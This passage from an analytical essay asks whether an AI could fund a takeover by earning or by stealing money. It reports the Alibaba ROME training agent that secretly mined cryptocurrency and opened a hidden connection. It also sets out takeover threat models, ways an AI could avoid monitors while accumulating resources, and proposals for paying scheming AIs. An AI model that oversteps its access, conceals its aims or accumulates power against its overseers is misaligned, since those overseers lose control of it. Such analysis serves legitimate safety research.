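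Investigators know what the money is for largely because they know the workers are North Korea's. Monitors from 11 countries found that the income goes to organisations involved in weapons development, among other things. 38 North's *Assessing the MSMT's DPRK IT Worker Threat Report* (2025) points out that the monitors did not say whether the workers' main mission is to earn money or whether they increasingly combine earning with theft. People who may have been such workers took cryptocurrency worth $62.5 million from an online game called Munchables. An employer may be unable to tell a worker who only wants the salary from one who is waiting for a chance to steal.

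Once investigators know whose the earned money is, they pursue it much as they would stolen money. In October 2026, the US Treasury sanctioned two Russians it accused of laundering the IT workers' pay, one of whom had allegedly laundered at least $3.5 million since January 2025 (Greig, 2026, *US sanctions Russians, North Koreans for laundering IT worker earnings*).

### Diverted chips and stolen coins

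North Korea also steals, and theft brings in more money. It stole $1.2 billion in cryptocurrency in 2024, according to Dawn's *North Korea using crypto, IT workers to dodge UN sanctions*, at least one and a half times what its remote workers were earning. The US State Department puts the total for 2025 at more than $2 billion, according to Global Sanctions' *US Department of State statement on DPRK sanctions monitoring report* (2026).

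The thefts are measured more precisely than the workers' earnings. Monitors could attribute $1.4 billion of the 2025 total to a single exchange, Bybit, in February, because Bybit knew what it had lost. Nobody can add up the wages of unidentified workers, so the upper estimate of what they earn is more than twice the lower one.

The Binance theft of late October 2026 was larger than all of these together. Hackers took about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange, and North Korea's remote workers would need between 8 and 18 years to earn that much at the estimated rates. The theft was noticed and the FBI blamed a North Korean group for it within weeks, as The Record reported in November in *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft*.

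Binance did not notice the preparations in time. They took months and included sham job interviews and the hijacking of one of Binance's AI tools, according to its own investigation, as reported by Futurism. The security executive Ori Segal told The Jerusalem Post that the tool was the only new element and that the other steps needed no AI. If people can carry out such a theft, investigators could not tell from the theft alone whether an AI had planned it. They might well blame human hackers first, as the intelligence agencies do in the story of Sable.

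Something like this happened on a small scale at Alibaba. In March 2026, the Axios article *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* drew attention to *Let It Flow* (2025), a paper by a team affiliated with the company. While the team was training an agent called ROME, Alibaba's firewall reported a burst of security violations from the training servers. Some of the traffic looked like cryptocurrency mining, in which computers earn coins by doing calculations for a currency's network.

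The team first treated the violations as an ordinary incident, perhaps caused by a wrong setting or an outside attacker, but they kept recurring at irregular times. The team then compared the alerts with its training logs and found that they coincided with episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code. The agent had used the team's chips for mining and opened a hidden connection to an outside computer, although none of its tasks required either.

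The team noticed the suspicious traffic first and worked out later that an AI was responsible. It could do both because it owned the servers, monitored them with a firewall and kept records of everything the agent did. A victim without the agent's logs would have seen the mining traffic but probably kept looking for a human intruder.

The agent's purpose in mining the coins is the least certain part of the incident. The team calls the mining an "instrumental side effect" of training, meaning that the agent stumbled on it while learning to use tools. They report no evidence that the agent had a plan for the coins and don't give the coins' value. The team responded by tightening restrictions and changing the training.

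This is one incident, and it was discovered because the alarms worked. Nobody knows how many similar incidents, small thefts or fictitious freelancers have gone unnoticed.

### What each route gives away

The signals change with the amount of money. The table separates those that point to the money from those that point to an AI.

| | At thousands of dollars | At millions of dollars or more |
|---|---|---|
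| Earning: signs of the money | A few payments and a server bill, much like any freelancer's | Thousands of clients or one very profitable firm, tax filings, heavy use of servers |
| Earning: signs of an AI | Typing that is too fast or too even, obedience to hidden instructions | Many accounts with the same style, device or bank |
| Stealing: signs of the money | A complaint if the victim notices, or a security alert | A loss too large to miss, and coins that investigators can trace |
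| Stealing: signs of an AI | Logs that match the alerts, if the AI runs on the victim's own machines | Few, if human hackers could have done the same |

An AI that earns small sums honestly is harder to notice than one that steals them, unless its customers test whether workers are machines. A theft of $90 might also go uninvestigated, but living on such thefts creates a new victim each time, unlike living on paid work such as translation. When the sums are large, people notice theft almost at once but earnings gradually, through links between accounts and the demand for servers.

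Earning attracts less attention than stealing from day to day, but an AI that earns its money has to avoid detection for much longer. It needs clients, platforms and banks to keep dealing with it for months or years, and if someone connects its accounts halfway through, it loses its future income and perhaps its balance. An AI that steals $6.3 billion in one go may need nothing more from the victim by the time the theft is noticed, although it still has to spend the money while people are hunting for it.

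Whether an AI earns or steals its money reveals little about its purpose, which observers can infer mainly from what it buys. Buying more servers would look like what any growing technology firm does, but paying for weapons research would be harder to explain as ordinary business. Karnofsky expects some warning signs before an AI takeover but doubts they would be enough to stop it. He compares the situation to civil wars and revolutions, in which people can start fighting very quickly once they see a chance of winning.

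## Whether earning makes a takeover more plausible

The simplest reason to think that earning makes takeover arguments more plausible is that an AI can earn money wherever somebody wants work done, but can steal it only where somebody's security fails. An argument that begins with paid work also relies on abilities that developers train and advertise, such as writing, programming and answering customers. Developers try to train the same systems not to break into other people's computers.

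Earning also lets an AI gain resources while it behaves well. In Cold Takes, the AIs' good behaviour while they wait increases their numbers and power. People who monitor AI systems look mainly for lying, stealing and sabotage. If a copy only translates manuals, and does it well, monitors find nothing wrong and customers send it more work.

The main weakness of the earning route is that it is slow and depends on people at nearly every stage. While the AI saves up, its customers may run out of work for it, a bank may ask for documents, or a newer model may do the same job for less.

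Stealing money used to require much rarer skills than earning it, but that advantage of earning is shrinking. Salib and Goldstein note in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026) that in April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it considered too good at finding and exploiting security flaws to release publicly. An AI with such abilities might find it easier to steal a million dollars than to complete 11,000 translation jobs.

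The safer assumption, earning or theft, depends on how much money the argument requires. Earning is a reasonable assumption for a few thousand dollars, because some jobs already pay far more than they cost an AI to do. Theft is more believable for several million dollars needed quickly, since human hackers regularly steal such sums and all 15 of Andon Labs' AI-run businesses lost money. Growth that lasts for years is harder to finance by theft. At $1 an hour per copy, even the $6.3 billion stolen from Binance would run only about 720,000 copies for a year, and the thief would then have to steal as much again to keep them running.

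### An alternative or a further requirement

Adding an earning route can raise or lower the chance of a takeover, depending on how the argument uses it. Suppose an escaped AI that wants to take over has a 30% chance of being able to steal enough starting capital, a 20% chance of being able to earn enough, and a 10% chance of taking over once it has the capital.

| How the AI gets its capital | Chance of getting it | Chance of a takeover |
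|---|---|---|
| Theft only | 30% | 3% |
| Theft or earning, whichever works | 1 − (70% × 80%) = 44% | 4.4% |
| Theft followed by earning, both needed | 30% × 20% = 6% | 0.6% |

The last two rows assume that the ability to earn the money and the ability to steal it are independent. They probably aren't, since a capable AI is likely to be good at both. If every AI that could earn the money could also steal it, allowing earning as an alternative would leave the total at 3%. Requiring both would lower it to 2%, a smaller drop than if the abilities were independent. But an extra requirement never raises the total, and an extra alternative lowers it only if the AI chooses badly, for example by trying to earn the money first and getting caught before it can steal any.

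Tegmark's escaped Prometheus could have used credit card fraud instead of earning money. Karnofsky's escaped AI must also earn money after hacking its first servers, unless it could keep hacking. Karnofsky offers his scenarios only as examples, though, and warns against counting on any particular way of stopping such AIs. A reader who doubts that the AI could make money in quantitative finance has ruled out only one route.

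Earning matters much less if the AI's owner is likely to supply the resources anyway. If the AI has a 90% chance of getting enough from its owner, with theft as a backup, the chance of a takeover is 9.3%. Adding the earning route raises it to 9.4%. Karnofsky's default world, where companies run hundreds of millions of copies for profit, is an example.

Detail can also mislead readers. A story in which an AI hacks a server, trades currencies, sets up a company and rents a warehouse is easier to picture than one in which the AI gets money somehow. The detailed story may therefore seem more likely, even though each added detail can only lower its probability.

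### From the first million to power

With $1 million, an AI could run about 114 copies for a year, or run fewer and hire a lawyer and some helpers. Neither the copies nor the staff would stop a court from freezing its account or the police from seizing its servers. States have armies and laws, and most people obey the state without being paid to. Without comparable protection, an AI that became rich would mainly give the tax authorities more reason to pursue it.

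The best-known takeover accounts therefore need a good deal more after the first million:

| Account | What the AI still needs | How far money helps |
|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky, when AI is scarce | Hardware for a huge number of copies, then weapons | It rents hardware, but weapons also take research, factories and helpers |
| Karnofsky, when AI is everywhere | A base that people can't shut down, and AIs elsewhere that will join in | It buys the base but not the cooperation |
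| Tegmark | Public trust and election victories | It pays for news channels, local jobs and bribes |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Discoveries that make Sable superintelligent | It pays for chips and laboratories, but the discoveries depend on ability |

Karnofsky's AIs can start without defeating any state, as long as their headquarters is as risky to attack as many fairly small countries are today. They could also hide a large population underground or split it between several sites. From there they might develop biological weapons, or get people to manufacture robots with hidden controls. If AIs already operate military drones for their owners, they might use those to defend some territory, or make a deal with a government for protection.

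Money pays for only part of a takeover. Infiltrating the world's computers takes skill more than cash, and AIs that fly drones for an army get them from the army. The step from wealth to power depends mostly on new weapons, security holes, or AIs in many places acting together. Each of these is a bigger assumption than AIs earning their first million. An AI that can do such things can probably find starting capital somehow, so doubts about freelancing hardly weaken the argument. Without those abilities, even a fortune wouldn't bring an AI much closer to taking over.

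### Trading instead of taking over

All this assumes the AI wants power and saves up to get it. Matthew Barnett, of the AI start-up Mechanize, thinks an AI that can earn what it wants has less reason to seize it. In *Consider granting AIs freedom* (2024), he expects AI systems with goals of their own to appear well before any AI is strong enough to take over the world. Because their owners could switch them off or retrain them at any time, these AIs would have good reason to hide their goals and try to escape. If the law let them own property and make contracts, they could pursue the same goals openly.

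Barnett's example is an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible. If it has roughly human abilities, stealing or fighting for paperclips is risky, because people may deactivate it and it will then get no more. If it can work for wages, it can buy them instead. Barnett accepts that an AI that valued theft for its own sake would still steal, but he thinks few AIs would have such goals.

The choice can be written as a simple comparison. An AI that cares only about its own goals will attempt a takeover if

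p × V > T

where p is its chance of success, V is what winning is worth to it, and T is what it gets by continuing to trade. Failure is assumed to leave it with nothing. If winning is worth 100 and trading is worth 10, the AI will try once its chance of success passes 10%. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* points out that the classic arguments for AI risk assume an easy takeover, in which case p is close to 1 and trade has little appeal. When success is uncertain, the AI has a real decision to make.

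Honest earning affects both sides of this comparison. Higher wages raise T, which gives the AI more to lose. But the AI can spend its savings on computing power and helpers, which raises p. Barnett's argument works as long as T/V rises faster than p.

One commenter on Barnett's post replied that giving AIs property to stop them from deceiving us is like giving burglars our money so that they needn't sneak in at night. The commenter argued that whatever the law forbids, some AI will gain by secretly doing it. An AI that wants paperclips can get more of them if it can own property, but it might get more still if it could also start a pandemic, since AIs don't fall ill. Barnett answered that people have different goals too, and that they mostly keep the peace because committing crimes usually leaves them worse off. The commenter thought this underrated how much people want to fit in, which AIs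 may not.

Barnett also appealed to a standard theory of war. Fighting destroys things, so two rational sides can nearly always find a settlement that both prefer to fighting. In an example that Salib and Goldstein give, a war between humans and AIs would destroy 20% of all resources and each side would have an even chance of winning. Each can then expect 40% from a war, and both gain from any deal that gives them more. But changing the odds changes what a deal offers the weaker side:

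| Chance that the AIs win | Share destroyed by war | Share that humans could get in a deal |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 40–60% |
| 99% | 20% | 1–21% |
| 99% | 1% | 1–2% |

So the theory predicts a settlement, but not necessarily a good one for people. Barnett's critic made the same point, arguing that AIs acting together could demand more and more as they stood to lose less from war, until all they offered people was a painless death. That extreme requires AIs that coordinate well and don't care about people at all. But even in less extreme cases, the table shows that AIs' willingness to trade protects people only if people have something to sell or can make the AIs lose a lot by attacking.

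Humans and AI systems may also fail to reach a settlement even when one is possible. Goldstein argues in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* that two common causes of war are especially likely between them. The first is that the sides may misjudge each other's strength, because people will find it hard to measure what AI systems can do. The second is that neither side may be able to convince the other that it will keep a deal later.

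### Whether shared law would protect people

The economist Robin Hanson made an earlier version of the case for trade in *Prefer Law to Values* (2009), a post on the blog Overcoming Bias. He asks readers to imagine that they must choose a new country to live in. They would look for a place where they could prosper without fear of robbery, and would care much less how its people answered a survey about their values. Hanson thinks people should choose their future robots the same way. While robots are about as capable as people, both sides gain from trade under a law that both accept. Once robots are far more capable, people would resemble retirees who live on their property in a foreign country.

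Retirees have little work to sell, so Hanson's case depends on the robots respecting property. He hopes they will apply the same law to people as to each other. They would then have a selfish reason to leave people's property alone, since a robot that helps to rob humans weakens the rules that protect its own savings.

Salib and Goldstein quote a historical example in which the Portuguese Inquisition targeted rich merchants of Jewish descent and took everything they owned. Foreign merchants then grew reluctant to do business with Portuguese ones, because the Inquisition might imprison a debtor and they would never be repaid. The seizures damaged trade, as Hanson's reasoning predicts, but they happened anyway, and the merchants' wealth had made them targets.

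One reader of Hanson's post objected that fair markets have existed only where something stopped the powerful from cheating, and that nothing would stop a single dominant AI. Another asked why engineers who could build robots to obey the law couldn't give them other good values too. Hanson's argument is most useful if engineers can't do that, but self-interest and other robots can still make robots with strange goals obey the law.

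Thompson (2025), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, considers what happens when nobody can make a superintelligent AI keep the law. If several AIs compete and people can move between them, each has a reason to treat people well. If one AI rules everyone, it does better by living off what people produce than by destroying them, as a sensible dictator does. If the AI has no long-term interest in people, they can still withhold future work, so it has a reason to buy from them on credit rather than rob them. People are worse off in each case than in the one before. Thompson calls this result optimistic, and it is compared with extinction, but in the last two cases people have no rival ruler to turn to.

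### Property and contracts for AIs

Salib, a law professor, and Goldstein, a philosopher, work out the trade argument in most detail. They model humans and AIs as two players who can attack or leave each other alone:

- If neither attacks, each gets 3,000 points.
- If both attack, each gets 1,000.
- If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing.

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other side does, so both attack and end up with 1,000 instead of 3,000. Salib and Goldstein think present law puts people and capable AIs in this position. The law treats an AI as its owner's property, so the owner can replace it whenever a more obedient model becomes available. Threatening the AI with punishment does little to deter it, because it already expects to lose everything.

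"AI Rights for Human Safety" proposes giving AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue people who damage them, as companies can. Humans might, for instance, trade computing power for a cancer cure. In the paper's model, each such trade gives both sides 3 points, and the trading has no fixed end. After 1,667 trades, each side has more than the 5,000 points it could get by attacking, so attacking is worthwhile only for a side that expects the other to attack.

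The result depends on how much the players care about the distant future. Salib and Goldstein leave this out and write that including it would generally mean only that more trades were needed. But if each trade counts for just 0.1% less than the one before, an endless series of trades is worth 3 ÷ 0.001 = 3,000 points, which is less than 5,000. A 0.1% chance per trade that somebody replaces the AI has the same effect. With one trade a day, that is a 31% chance of replacement per year, and AI companies now release new models every few months. An AI that expects to be obsolete soon may prefer to attack, or may give up because it would lose. More valuable trades would change the answer again, since at 30 points each the endless series is worth 30,000.

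People must also keep having something to sell. Salib and Goldstein rely on comparative advantage, the principle that a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour should hire an accountant for her taxes even if she could do them faster herself. They imagine an AI whose only goal is to find prime numbers and that is better than people at everything. If it is short of chips, it gains by paying people to maintain its servers, since that frees its chips to look for primes. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that if it is short of energy, which people also need to live, it does better to take the energy and let them starve. They also accept that rights would be useless against an AI strong enough to win while losing almost nothing.

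Rights would also make it much easier for an AI to build up starting capital. Marta Reis could open a bank account in her own name, rent a server and sue a client who didn't pay. Suppose that, in the invented example, rights raise an escaped AI's chance of earning enough from 20% to 60%. The chance of a takeover then rises from 4.4% to 7.2%. To offset that increase, the rights would have to dissuade about two in five of the AIs that would otherwise attempt a takeover.

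Salib and Goldstein favor giving AIs rights. In their model, an AI of moderate power will almost certainly attack if it has no rights, so at worst rights would delay the conflict. They concede that the delay could be disastrous if the AI used its savings to become unbeatable. They would therefore forbid AIs to invest in weapons or political influence, or to improve themselves without human oversight, and would require them to report how they use their computing power. Penalties would depend on how much a violation helped the AI gain power, because the violation might not have harmed anyone yet.

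They would also deny AIs any right to reproduce, because copying is so easy that AIs could soon outnumber people many times over. This rule would forbid Karnofsky's copies from spending their money on making more copies. Marta Reis could keep her $90 and spend it on a bigger dictionary, but she couldn't use it to copy herself. The rule would be hard to enforce against an AI that had a human ally to rent its servers, and nobody has tested whether regulators could detect such an arrangement. Even so, it would let an honest AI earn money lawfully, and a dishonest AI would have something to lose.

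Other writers defend economic rights for different reasons. Windfall Trust's *AI Rights for Human Flourishing* argues that property and contract rights would improve economic results when AI workers are spread throughout the economy. *Against Coercion* (2026) proposes a "Synthetic Social Contract" under which AIs would pay taxes, bear legal liability and refuse to serve people who act in bad faith. An AI free to refuse bad instructions could also refuse good ones, including an instruction to shut down.

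### Paying AIs to cooperate

Some researchers propose starting with more limited deals. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* (2025) suggests paying AIs that have their own goals but are too weak to have a good chance of taking over. In return, these AIs would help prevent takeovers by later, stronger AIs. Nardo's *Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs* (2025) describes a contract in which an AI promises to be safe and useful for a fixed term, such as 2026 to 2028, and people pay it afterwards if they can verify that it kept its word.

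Such a payment would meet stricter tests of honest earning than most of the income in takeover stories, because the customer knows that an AI does the work and the owner of the hardware agrees to pay the AI. The payment could still become starting capital. If a developer pays in computing power and lets the AI decide how to use it, the AI receives the same resource that Karnofsky's escaped AI has to rent.

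There has been one small test with real money. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* (2026) describes how Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and Kyle Fish of Anthropic gave Claude 3 Opus tasks it didn't want to do, to see whether it would object openly instead of misleading them. In some versions they offered up to $4,000 for causes of its choice. Claude took the deals it was offered more than 75% of the time, and the researchers donated the $4,000. But offering money made no more difference than offering a chance to take the objection to Fish, who is responsible for the welfare of Anthropic's models. Claude may have cared more about being heard than about being paid. Because the money went to charity, the test can't show what an AI would do with savings.

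AIs may not trust such offers. Researchers routinely put models in invented situations to see how they behave, so a model has good reason to suspect that a generous deal is another test. Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* explains that people control so much of what an AI experiences that the AI can hardly check what they tell it. Some researchers therefore want companies to mark real offers with a label that they never use falsely, and to compensate AIs they have deceived in safety tests. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* favours deals that both sides can complete and check soon, because these don't depend on promises about the distant future.

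The terms of a deal could also backfire. Transformer gives the example of a developer that pays an AI $5,000 for each piece of evidence that it has been scheming. The AI might decide to scheme, keep the evidence and sell it. Salib adds that confessing could leave the AI worse off even if the developer pays, because the developer will probably then retrain it or decide not to release it. A deal with one copy also may not bind the others.

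Because of these problems, paying AI systems is a poor substitute for checking what they do, but the experiments cost little. Even an AI that can't be trusted with a salary might accept a small reward for reporting another copy's theft.

### Disagreements about facts and about takeover

Much of this dispute is about facts that later evidence could settle:

- How long AIs will want anything that people can sell them.
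- Whether copies and rival models will act together against people or compete with each other.
- How likely a takeover attempt would be to succeed, and how much it would destroy.
- Whether people and AIs can make promises that the other side believes.

Barnett and his critic could agree on all four and still disagree about whether a particular future was a takeover. Suppose that by 2080 AIs own 95% of the world's property, all of it bought with honest earnings, and people live comfortably on their investments, like Hanson's retirees. A majority then votes to limit how much AIs may own, but the vote has no effect because AIs run the courts, the banks and the police.

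Karnofsky's "defeat" requires people to be killed, enslaved or forcibly contained, and none of that has happened here. The scenario does fit the broader definition of takeover, in which AI systems control humanity's future against human wishes, at least from the day of the vote. Whether it fits before the vote is less clear, because people agreed to every sale. *Gradual Disempowerment*, by Kulveit and colleagues, describes people losing influence without any AI seeking power, a concern that would have applied decades earlier.

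Barnett might not object to the outcome even after the vote. In *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy* (2025), he asks why AIs with sufficiently sophisticated minds should not be free to become powerful, when we allow human children to grow up and do so. On that view, it matters a great deal whether the AIs earned their property or stole it. Karnofsky accepts that AIs may deserve rights and would welcome a compromise that respected them. But he doesn't expect AIs that could defeat us entirely to compromise, and he fears a world run for goals that have nothing to do with what people value. If he is right about those goals, it would matter little that the AIs had paid for everything they owned.
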